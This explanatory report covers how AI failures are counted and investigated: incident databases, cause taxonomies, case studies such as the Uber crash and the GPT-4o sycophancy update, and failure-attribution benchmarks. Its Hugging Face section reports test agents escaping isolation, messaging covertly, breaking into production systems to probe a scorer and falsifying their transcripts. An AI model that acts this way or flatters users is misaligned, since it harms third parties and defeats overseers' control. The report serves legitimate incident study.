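A job on 10,000 GPUs would therefore have one incident every 15 days at Meta's rate and every eight days at ByteDance's. Ma and colleagues cite Google's estimate of one every week or two when training its Gemini models. These figures agree on the order of magnitude but measure different things. Meta counted interruptions, whereas most of ByteDance's incidents did not interrupt anything. Counting only the three visible failures, ByteDance's rate would be one in about 12 million GPU-hours.

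ByteDance's rate may also have changed. AEGIS found 13 incidents in the first half of its deployment and five in the second. Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of defective GPUs, which is reasonable, but if the rate were constant and incidents were independent, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in ten.

An average incident rate per GPU-hour can mislead a smaller user, because most GPUs would never cause an incident, while a defective one might do so repeatedly. If the parcel depot trained its model on eight GPUs for two weeks, it would use about 2,700 GPU-hours, and ByteDance's rate would imply roughly one chance in 700 of an incident. To estimate its own risk, the depot would need to know what share of GPUs are defective. That share can't be calculated from Zheng's count of 40 defective GPUs without the number of GPUs in the fleet.

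These studies observe real defects under real workloads, which fault injection can't do. But only a handful of companies run clusters large enough to collect such data, and they choose what to publish. The three ByteDance studies also share several authors and the company's infrastructure, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. An outside researcher can test the detection methods on other hardware, but can't check the incident counts without access to the operators' records.

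## Incident databases and safety reports by sector

Anyone can read the public databases of AI incidents, which consist mostly of cases that reached the press. The AI Incident Database (AIID), a project of the non-profit Responsible AI Collaborative, relies on people to submit reports and editors to review them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches the news for AI incidents.

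### How an event becomes a record

Anyone can submit a report to the AIID, and an editor then decides whether it describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged event of harm or near harm in which an AI system played an important part. The event must be specific, and the harm must go beyond ordinary inconvenience. The editor also asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

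If the parcel depot's model misread a postcode and a patient went without medicine, the case would qualify for the AIID once somebody reported it publicly. It would also qualify, as a near harm, if a stranger in the wrong town opened the parcel and got it to the patient just in time. It would usually not qualify if the barcode check caught the misreading, because a built-in safeguard had worked as designed. The AIID therefore leaves out most masked errors. It also leaves out failures that stay inside a test, but a test can lead to an incident if its effects spread. In incident 1828, from October 2026, AI agents attempted exploits on the website of the research organisation Epoch AI while another company was evaluating the agents' safety.

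Editors don't rule on whether an allegation is true, and many entries are not failures of the AI system. Atherton and McGregor include deliberate misuse, such as fraud with a cloned voice, even if the software worked as its maker intended. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026 into ten themes. Four themes cover scams, political influence, sexual imagery and other misuse of synthetic media, and together they account for 76 incidents (51%). In most of those 76, a person caused the harm on purpose.

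Other collections use different criteria for what counts as an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus on the definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) criticises AIAAIC, another public collection, for including industrial waste from a Microsoft data centre.

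In the AIID, all reports about the same event, including those of a later lawsuit over it, share one incident number. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) counted more than 3,000 reports on over 750 incidents, about four per incident. By mid-November 2026 the numbering had reached 1828, though editors retire a number when they merge duplicates.

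Repeated failures are harder to count. In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) proposed the term "variant" for a further incident with the same system, similar causes and similar harms. Editors can still give a repeat its own incident number if a separate record would be useful, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) lists whether to record one incident or many as an unresolved question. A single number can also cover harm to many people, such as Incident 1824, a Taiwanese romance scam that allegedly defrauded more than 20,000 people.

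### The OECD's automatic monitor

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* covers more events with less human judgement. It uses Event Registry, a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the procedure:

1. The system retrieves groups of articles with tags related to AI.
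2. Language models sort each group into incidents, where AI led to harm, hazards, where it plausibly could, and unrelated events.
3. The models then sort the individual articles, and the commonest label among them decides the label of the group.
4. A model writes a title, a summary and other details from three of the articles.
5. The system finds the ten most similar entries already in the monitor, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

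The OECD's system adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to become a separate event. Coverage of a trial two years after a crash could therefore create a second entry, whereas an AIID editor would attach it to the first.

Grouping also goes wrong within those four days. The monitor has two entries for 12 September 2026 about the same call by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down AI development. An entry from 4 September wrongly combines the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents with a separate copyright lawsuit.

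The monitor also classifies a call to slow down as a hazard, though it isn't a failure. Eight of the 17 newest entries on 14 September were hazards, including warnings from a Chinese minister and a United Nations official. The site listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards at that point, but about 17,048 when its newest entry was two days later. Merged or reclassified entries could explain the drop. The total is a rough count of news topics and a poor measure of how many AI systems have failed.

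### Inferring causes from news reports

News reports of AI incidents usually make clear what the system was for, sometimes how it worked, and rarely why it failed. Pittaras and McGregor (2022), in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, designed the Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy for such incomplete accounts.

An annotator first labels the system's goal, such as translation, and looks up earlier incidents involving systems with the same goal. The annotator uses the technologies in those incidents, along with expert knowledge, to infer how the new system probably worked. The annotator then narrows the comparison to incidents with similar technology and infers the likely technical causes. Each label comes with a passage from the reports and a written explanation. The annotator marks the label "known" if it is nearly certain and "potential" if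 it is only reasonably likely.

Incident 1825 shows how little there may be to go on. On 9 November 2026, an autonomous bus in the Japanese city of Toyooka swerved to avoid a large oncoming vehicle and hit a stone wall. Nobody was hurt. It was the first day of the service, and the city's notice gave the cause as unknown. An annotator might label the case like this:

| Part of the taxonomy | Label | Certainty | Reason |
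|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Autonomous driving | Known | The city calls it an autonomous bus |
| Method | A learned model that recognises vehicles | Potential | The bus detected the oncoming vehicle, but the notice doesn't say how |
| Failure cause | The system misjudged the distance to the wall | Potential | The bus hit the wall while swerving |
| Failure cause | The system gave too much weight to avoiding the vehicle | Potential | The bus hit the wall while swerving |

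The last two rows have the same evidence but would require different repairs. The notice doesn't rule out a mechanical fault in the steering either.

Pittaras and McGregor applied the taxonomy to 41 incidents and marked 48.68% of the labels as known. Their averages per incident imply about 49 labels for goals, 100 for methods and 155 for failure causes. They consider goals nearly always known. If all 49 goal labels were known, only about 99 of the 255 technical labels for methods and failure causes (39%) were, and the rest were informed guesses.

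Comparing new incidents with earlier ones can also reinforce a wrong guess. If the first few annotators attribute driving incidents to distribution shift, later annotators will see that label whenever they look up a similar case. Distribution shift could then become the most common cause in the database without any new evidence for it. Researchers can reduce this problem by counting only the known labels, but this excludes many of the incidents whose causes are hardest to see from outside.

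According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, nobody had applied any of the main taxonomies of causes or harms to the full database by July 2026. The MIT AI Risk Repository's tracker uses language models to classify AIID incidents because human review is becoming impractical, according to its *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026). The accuracy of these labels needs careful testing. In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), a model identified which work tasks each incident involved. Its agreement with the researchers rose from a kappa of 0.76 to 0.97 after they refined the instructions, but they measured both values on the same 100 incidents, so the second is probably too high. Models also can't recover technical details that journalists didn't report.

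### Newer counts of causes

Researchers who study incidents with documented causes have more to work with. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) analysed 150 production incidents in systems that combine several AI components. Of these, 97 came from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies. The study sorted them by the place where the failure began:

| Where the failure began | Incidents | Share |
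|---|---|---|
| Retrieval of documents for the model | 38 | 25.3% |
| Generation of the model's answer | 31 | 20.7% |
| Tools | 29 | 19.3% |
| Orchestration, which coordinates the steps | 28 | 18.7% |
| Integration with other software | 24 | 16.0% |

Within these categories, 8.0% of all the incidents involved a model that invented content after receiving noisy material, 7.3% involved a mismatch between users' queries and the stored documents, and 6.7% involved a timeout that spread to other services. The order of the five categories is uncertain, because chance would produce differences at least this large about half the time if all five were equally common. The study included only incidents with a documented root cause, so it excludes failures that nobody could explain.

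Two labellers in that study reached a kappa of 0.84 after two rounds of reconciliation. Agreement was also high in two studies of cloud services that run AI models. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) reports a kappa of 0.89 for four groups of root causes, measured on 31 of its 156 incidents. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025) reports 0.93, the highest value from several rounds of labelling.

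Labellers agree less when they work from press reports. For *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), two researchers matched 874 AIID incidents to types of failure and reached a kappa of 0.71 after two practice rounds. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) covers 1,331 incidents involving children, most of them from the OECD's monitor. Its labellers agreed somewhat more on the type of harm than on the failure mode (Krippendorff's alpha, which also allows for chance, was 0.73 and 0.67). Missing technical detail is a likely reason, since a reader of a news story can usually tell who was hurt but not which component failed. However, the studies used different categories, so their figures don't isolate the effect of relying on press reports.

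Perfect agreement between labellers can also hide a problem with the categories. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) sorts incidents into six classes. An outside engineer labelled 20 of the incidents without seeing the original labels and chose the same class every time. Two of the 20 involved legal advice or citations that a language model had invented. Both labellers classified these by the resulting legal liability, although the mechanism belonged to another class. Their agreement shows that they followed the same rule, but a count of causes based on their labels would miss the two invented answers.

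*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) argues that fuller records would let investigators explain incidents more precisely, for example by finding out whether the instructions to human raters had biased the feedback used to train a model. The paper notes that the EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents. A 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice also asked for a root-cause analysis and, as far as possible, the chain of events.

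### Roads, hospitals and courts

In some sectors, companies must report incidents whether or not journalists cover them. In 2021, the US road-safety regulator ordered companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving or driver assistance. California's rules for testing self-driving cars introduced reports on disengagements, in which the automated system stops driving or the test driver takes over. Manufacturers of medical devices must tell the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused, and about malfunctions that could cause such harm if they happened again.

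Courts have no equivalent system for invented citations, which usually come to light when a judge or an opposing lawyer looks up a cited decision and can't find it.

| Sector | What leads to a record | What is easy to establish | What often remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road vehicles | A reportable crash or a disengagement | What the vehicle did | Whether the cause lay in detection, planning or human supervision |
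| Medical devices | A suspected injury or a dangerous malfunction | Which device was in use | Whether the device contributed to the injury |
| Courts | Somebody checks a citation | That the cited decision doesn't exist | Which tool invented it, and why nobody noticed |

Totals are hard to compare across sectors because each sector records different kinds of events. A disengagement in a self-driving car may be a sensible precaution by the test driver, and a company can have fewer by driving on easier roads. An injury report to the FDA may concern a device that worked properly. An invented citation in a court filing is nearly always an error, but it goes unrecorded if no judge or opposing party checks it.

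The AIID's batch from May to July 2026 includes at least nine incidents with robotaxis and nine with false or faulty citations in legal proceedings, but only one with a surgical navigation system. In the surgical case, a patient had a stroke during a sinus operation in May 2023, and the claim that the system contributed remains an allegation. The counts don't show that surgery is safer, because linking a stroke to software takes expert evidence, while a passer-by can film a robotaxi on a railway track.

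The batch doesn't show what happened in those three months either, since only two of the 18 robotaxi and court incidents are dated between May and July. Atherton explains that clusters partly reflect what the editors were researching. For instance, after reports of manipulated election videos in Kosovo, he looked for earlier local cases that had received little attention abroad.

Some records explain the cause of an incident more fully than others. The titles of the robotaxi incidents mostly describe what a vehicle did, such as entering a flooded road or a closed construction zone. The title of a delivery robot incident also gives a cause, attributing a collision with a bus shelter to a failure to detect glass. In the court cases, the record usually shows both that a language model produced a false citation or quotation and that a lawyer filed it without catching the mistake. Under the AIID's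 rules, a false citation in a private draft would not normally count as an incident, because nobody had relied on it.

### Why counts can't rank systems

One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure can occur in real use, especially if the company has admitted it or an official investigation has confirmed it. Expert lists and fault injection can't establish this. The absence of cases is much weaker evidence that a failure doesn't occur, because it may have gone unnoticed or stayed inside a company. Paeth and colleagues conclude from their review of the AI Incident Database (AIID) that uncertainty about causes and the extent of harm is unavoidable.

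To compare systems, a researcher also needs the exposure, meaning how much each system was used. Suppose two companies sell software for reading postcodes:

| | Depots using the software | Recorded incidents | Incidents per 100 depots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 1,000 | 10 | 1 |
| Product B | 100 | 5 | 5 |

Product A has twice as many incidents but a fifth of the rate, so ranking the products by count would put them in the wrong order.

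Dividing by the number of depots solves only part of the problem, because not every failure leads to a record:

expected records = amount of use × failures per use × share of failures recorded

Suppose the depots with product A handle parcels for private firms, which report one failure in ten, while the depots with product B serve the public, and the local paper reports every failure. Product A would then have had about 100 failures, or ten per 100 depots, compared with five per 100 for product B, which reverses the ranking again. Press interest and legal duties affect the last term of the formula, which is usually unknown.

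Trends over time have the same weakness. Using AIID data, Booth (2026) reported in TIME that incidents rose by 50% a year between 2022 and 2024. If AI use doubled each year over that period and the share of failures recorded stayed the same, incidents per use would have fallen by 25% a year. The OECD's monitor partly corrects for media attention by also showing incidents and hazards as a share of all AI news. That share has fallen, but growth in other AI news could lower it even if systems failed just as often.

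Atherton and McGregor advise against treating incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure and a clear account of what the database misses. Aviation has measured exposure in passenger miles for decades. Relative to passenger miles, deaths in air travel have fallen 81-fold since 1970, according to the AIID's explanation of its criteria. For robotaxis, miles driven would be a reasonable starting point, though a mile on an empty motorway involves different risks from a mile in a city centre. At least six of the robotaxi incidents in the 2026 batch involved Waymo and two involved Zoox, but comparing the companies' incident rates would require knowing how many miles each drove.

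## Investigations of single failures

Incident databases explain few of the many failures they list. Investigators try to establish why a single failure happened, using evidence that rarely reaches the press, such as software versions, sensor recordings and interviews with staff.

### How an investigation proceeds

Suppose the parcel depot learns that a refrigerated medicine addressed to 2071 has gone to 2041. An engineer might investigate as follows:

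1. Preserve the records. The engineer saves the photograph of the label, the logs and the exact version of the model before anyone retrains it.
2. Build a timeline. It shows that the wrong labels entered the training data last summer, the barcode scanner broke on Monday and the parcel arrived on Wednesday.
3. Reproduce the failure. The saved model reads the saved photograph as 2041 again.
4. Change one factor at a time. With the bar through the seven edited out, the model reads 2071. With the bar restored and the scanner working, the parcel goes to the right chute despite the misreading.
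5. Separate the triggering fault from the conditions that let it through. The wrong labels caused the misreading, and the broken scanner allowed it to become a failure.
6. Check the fix. The engineer retrains the model with correct labels and tests it on the saved photograph, on other barred sevens and on ordinary parcels, in case the retraining has broken something else.

Intermittent failures make the third and sixth steps harder. If a failure occurs in 5% of runs, a single clean run after a repair is very little evidence that the repair worked. An engineer would need 59 clean runs in a row before the chance of an unrepaired system producing them fell below 5% (0.95^59 ≈ 0.049).

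### One cause or several

One objection to root-cause analysis is that failures often have no single root cause, and investigators arrive at one only by choosing where to stop. At the depot, the team that prepares the data might blame the scanner, while the maintenance team might blame the labels.

Investigators usually list contributing factors, the conditions that made the failure possible, more likely or worse. They can test a technical factor by removing it and repeating the event, at least in a simulation. They can't rerun an accident with a different company culture, so the evidence for organisational factors (which STPA is used to identify in advance) comes from documents, interviews and comparisons with accepted practice. A list of factors can grow until it explains nothing, so investigators have to show how each factor contributed and which other possible factors they have ruled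 out.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An automated driving system was controlling the car, a modified Volvo, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but doesn't assign blame, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

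Investigators used Uber's recordings to work out what the driving system had made of the woman at each moment:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between the two paths above |
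| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The system discarded the woman's earlier positions whenever it changed her classification, and so lost the evidence that she was moving. If the classification stayed the same, it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle would follow its lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

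By the time the system recognised the danger, it could no longer prevent the collision within its braking limits. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in an emergency, without alerting the operator, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently for no reason. After that second, the system would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if doing so could still prevent a collision. Because braking could not prevent this one, the system sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

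A rough calculation from the published braking limits suggests that removing the one-second delay would not have prevented the collision. If the car had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, as hard as the system allowed, it would still have hit the pedestrian at 30–35 mph, because the system limited how quickly braking could build up. With the looser limit that Uber adopted after the crash, it would have hit her at 20–25 mph. Late recognition of the danger therefore mattered more than the delay.

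The NTSB also examined whether the operator could have prevented the crash. In the car's video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that people could see much further than the video suggests. Four nights after the crash, a police officer in dark clothing stood at the roadside with a bicycle while another drove the same car towards her at 5 mph. The driver saw her from 194 metres away. The test was easier than the real situation because the driver was moving slowly and expected to see somebody, but the woman was only about 107 metres away when the system first detected her, and nothing blocked the operator's view.

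The operator told investigators that her personal phone had been in her purse and she had been using the car's tablet. The tablet logged no interaction near the time of the crash, and a streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip. She had spent 34% of the driving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, and she looked up about one second before impact.

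Uber's decisions had made the system depend heavily on her attention. The company had reduced the crew from two operators to one in autumn 2017, and it rarely checked recordings from the operator-facing camera. It had no formal safety plan. It had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands.

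The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak supervision of operators and its failure to guard against their growing complacency as contributing factors, along with the pedestrian's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It ruled out fatigue, lack of training and mechanical defects. All six of its recommendations went to organisations, even though the probable cause was one person's conduct. The distinction between a probable cause and a contributing factor therefore had little effect on the changes the agency recommended.

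Volvo and Uber each simulated the crash to test possible remedies. Volvo varied the woman's speed and angle of crossing. Its own emergency braking would have prevented the collision in 17 of 20 versions, and in the other three the car would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber tested its software from September 2018, which braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her. By then, Uber had changed how the system combined sensor data, kept tracking history, predicted pedestrians' paths and braked. The result supports the new software as a whole but doesn't show which changes were necessary.

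### Three overlapping bugs at Anthropic

The Tempe investigators knew exactly which event they had to explain. In August 2025, users of Claude, the language model made by Anthropic, began to complain of worse answers, and it was unclear at first whether anything had failed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces the complaints to three bugs in the systems that run the model:

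| Bug | Began | Effect | First correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers intended for very long inputs | 5 August | Worse answers | 4 September |
| Some servers had a wrong configuration | 25 August | Occasional Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| New code exposed a bug in a compiler, which translates programs into instructions for a chip | 25 or 26 August | The likeliest next token sometimes disappeared from the choices | 4 September |

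The routing bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic shared work between servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, during the affected period had at least one request sent to the wrong kind of server. The share of requests affected was a poor guide to how many people would notice, because follow-up requests often went to the same server, so some people had repeated problems while others had none.

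The compiler bug went back further, to December 2024, when engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared and added a workaround. They later traced the problem to rounding. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others used 32-bit numbers, so they could give different results for which token was most likely. The engineers corrected this in August 2025 and removed the workaround. This exposed a second fault, which the workaround had also been masking, in a fast method for finding the most likely tokens. That method sometimes returned completely wrong results.

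The failure was hard to reproduce because it depended on which operations ran before and after, and even on whether debugging tools were switched on. Engineers eventually reduced it to a short program that gave correct results on ordinary processors but wrong ones on Google's AI chips. They confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. They reversed the change on Sonnet 4 anyway, which was a sensible precaution but left the cause of any problems with that model uncertain. On 12 September, the company announced in its public log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had identified an effect on another model, Opus 3, but the post-mortem five days later mentioned only a possible effect.

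Anthropic gives several reasons why its evaluations missed the bugs. Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so one corrupted token may not make the final answer wrong. The company also relied too much on noisy tests. On a test with 1,000 questions, each with an 80% chance of a correct answer, the number of correct answers would vary between runs with a standard deviation of about 13. If 0.8% of the requests went to the wrong server and all of those answers were wrong, the average score would fall by only about six. A test on correctly routed requests would not detect the routing bug. Anthropic has since decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its customers.

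The company's privacy rules also kept engineers from freely reading the conversations in which users had seen bad answers. This protected users but made failures harder to preserve and reproduce. Engineers had to rely more on user reports, and they did not immediately connect a surge of complaints on 29 August with that day's routine change.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

Bugs like Anthropic's are faults in the ordinary software around a model, but a failure that OpenAI had to explain in April 2025 came from training. An update to GPT-4o, then widely used in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

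OpenAI first attributed GPT-4o's sycophancy to too much emphasis on short-term feedback, in a statement quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). Its fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes a combination of changes. In reinforcement learning, the training program scores a model's answers with several reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. On 2 May 2025, the software developer Simon Willison, who had called the first explanation "relatively thin", compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage.

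Withdrawing the update restored the earlier behaviour, which is good evidence that something in the update caused the problem, but it doesn't show which change was responsible. In its early assessment, OpenAI said each change "may have played a part", and it published no experiment that separated them. Testing every combination of just three of the changes, those to user feedback, memory and the freshness of the data, would require eight trained versions. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, so testing them only one at a time could miss a failure that needs two or more of them together.

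Most test results before release were good, including those from OpenAI's standard evaluations and from a trial in which a small group of users seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. The user trial was also poorly suited to revealing it, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up ratings. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a model trained to earn those ratings will also look better in the trial.

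Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the quantitative results were positive, and later called this the wrong decision. It has since promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as possible grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. The reward signal and the decision to discount the testers both contributed to the failure, but they call for different remedies. Changing the reward might prevent this kind of flattery, while giving more weight to testers might also catch an unrelated problem that nobody has thought to measure.

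### Two reports on the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills escaped their isolated test environment and broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, without the safeguards OpenAI applies to its public products. On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which its staff carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research.

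The two investigations covered different parts of the event:

| | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | How did the intrusion happen, and why did the safeguards fail? | What did the agents do, and why? |
| Period | May to July | Mostly 7 to 13 July |
| Main evidence | The company's own systems and staff | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, and over 70,000 messages and files |
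| Outside involvement | Advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, checked key findings | The investigators were outsiders, but OpenAI set the scope and could remove non-public information |

OpenAI's report is the better source on the missed warnings. It found that the company's agents had begun leaving messages for one another in May, through a service meant only to supply them with software. On 26 May, an internal team saw some of this activity and cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff who investigated advised that the test did not need to stop. After a more serious alarm on 5 July, staff took the affected service offline and added restrictions, but the leaders of incident response did not know how important the agents' communication was. Testing resumed on 7 July, and the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between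 11 and 13 July.

OpenAI noticed suspicious activity in its own systems only on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that the company learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and was told they had already been cancelled. The news site CyberScoop reported that OpenAI considered the intrusion as much a failure of alignment (the agents' pursuit of the intended goals) as of security.

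According to METR, many of the agents had unintentionally been given impossible tasks. They looked for a way to get a passing score anyway, and about 1,200 of them exchanged messages, although they were supposed to be isolated. About 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked, whereas Fortune (2026) had reported in July that they were looking for test answers in Hugging Face's data. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had obtained an answer, but METR understands that OpenAI had never built that check.

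The remedy depends on the agents' motive. Hiding the answers more carefully would help if the agents were trying to steal them, but not if they were trying to deceive the scorer. Removing impossible tasks would eliminate one common trigger, but it would not fix the weak isolation or explain why people failed to stop the agents after earlier alarms.

Some of METR's evidence was unreliable because the agents had researched how to falsify their own transcripts. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, a figure that excludes any it failed to detect. The transcripts were also too long for three people to read in full, so the investigators delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The conclusion about motive is fairly well supported, because it draws on the messages as well as the agents' recorded reasoning, but the counts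 are less certain.

METR's staff and their Redwood colleague spent six days at OpenAI. The company had planned for two but invited them back twice, partly to provide a more complete set of transcripts. METR took no payment, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. The agreed scope excluded the events in May, the damage to OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned repairs. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. OpenAI used METR's work in preparing that report, so agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent investigations.

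### Early warnings and control of the evidence

In all four cases, people had seen signs of trouble before the failure or before they understood it. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks, and the company had caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules in the 11 months before the crash. Anthropic had received complaints from users, and OpenAI had its testers' impressions in one case and several security alarms in the other. The people in charge either did not connect these signs with a serious problem or gave more weight to reassuring evidence, such as a good test result.

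Hindsight makes warning signs look clearer than they were. Investigators start from a failure and search for warnings that preceded it, so they don't count similar warnings that no failure followed. If expert testers feel that something is off before every update, their unease is weak evidence that a particular update has a problem. Uber had introduced its one-second braking delay because it feared false alarms. To decide how readily to act on a warning, a company needs records of warnings it investigated without finding a problem, but reports on single failures rarely include these.

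Most of the evidence also came from the companies whose decisions were in question. This is partly unavoidable because they have the records and understand their own systems. Even the NTSB, which has a legal mandate to investigate, relied on Uber to play back the sensor data and on Uber and Volvo to run the simulations. But it could compare the car's movements in Uber's data with Volvo's separate recorders, and it could check the operator's story against records from the streaming service.

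Readers of a company's post-mortem usually can't make such comparisons, but they can give more weight to admissions that harm the company's reputation, such as OpenAI's account of overruling its testers. Statements that protect the company need more support. Anthropic states that it never lowers Claude's quality because of high demand, but its post-mortem contains no data that outsiders could use to test this.

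Inviting outside investigators helps, but a company can decline to invite them next time. METR acknowledges that it was aware of this risk and that this awareness influenced some of its judgements during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Hugging Face published its own technical account, which gives outsiders a second source on what happened in its systems. The published evidence about the 27 June decision to let the test continue comes from OpenAI.

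## Tests of methods for locating the cause of a failure

An investigation like OpenAI's or the NTSB's takes weeks of skilled work. Developers with a thousand failed agent runs can't investigate each one that way, so they want a program to identify the agent and the step responsible, a task called failure attribution. Researchers test these programs on failures for which they already have an answer, and count how often the program's answer matches theirs. The scores therefore depend on how the researchers decided on the right answers.

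### The earliest correction that would have helped

Who&When, the 2025 collection of failed runs mentioned earlier, looks for the decisive error, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success. For a failed run with steps 1 to T,

C = {t : the run succeeds if step t is corrected and the later steps run again}

t* = the smallest t in C

The responsible agent is the one that acted at step t*. Suppose a customer of the parcel depot asks about parcel 5813, which is still in the warehouse:

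| Step | What happens | Would correcting this step alone rescue the run? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The planner asks for the record of parcel 5813 | There is nothing to correct |
| 2 | The search agent returns the record of parcel 5831, which arrived on Monday | Yes |
| 3 | The checker confirms that the record is complete but overlooks the number | Yes, if it asks for a new search |
| 4 | The writer tells the customer that the parcel arrived on Monday | Yes, if it notices the wrong number |
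| 5 | The planner sends the letter, which doesn't mention the parcel number | There is nothing to correct |

The customer sees the mistake in step 4. C contains steps 2, 3 and 4, so step 2 is the decisive error and the search agent is responsible.

The definition works only if the corrections are modest. A planner with perfect foresight could have rescued the run at step 1 by warning that two parcels had similar numbers, although step 1 contains no mistake. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AgenTracer*, therefore told a language model to correct only the local error without revealing the solution. In one of their real cases, which resembles the depot's, agents had to find the region with the highest infant formula sales and named the wrong one. An untrained model attributed the failure to a program error at step 6, but another agent had opened a file with the wrong date at step 2. The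 evidence of that mistake appeared only at step 11.

### Three ways to read a log

Who&When contains 184 hand-labelled failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. Automatically generated systems produced 126 of the runs, which average 8.7 steps. The other 58 come from hand-built systems and average 51.6 steps. The original study tested three ways for a language model to find the error:

- it reads the whole log at once and names an agent and a step;
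- it reads one step at a time and stops when it believes it has reached the decisive error;
- it decides which half of the log contains the error, then divides that half again, until one step remains.

Small mistakes add up when a model repeatedly halves the log or reads it step by step. Narrowing 50 steps to one by halving takes about six decisions, and if each is right 90% of the time, all six are right only 53% of the time. A model that reads step by step and wrongly stops at 3% of harmless steps has a 47% chance of getting past 25 of them. Reading the whole log at once avoids both problems, but the model then has to find one sentence in a very long text.

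The best results in the original study were 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) repeated the three methods with GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.8-Max. When these newer models read the whole log, they identified the right agent in about 62% of runs but the exact step in only 15–18%. With halving, they identified the exact step in 32–38%.

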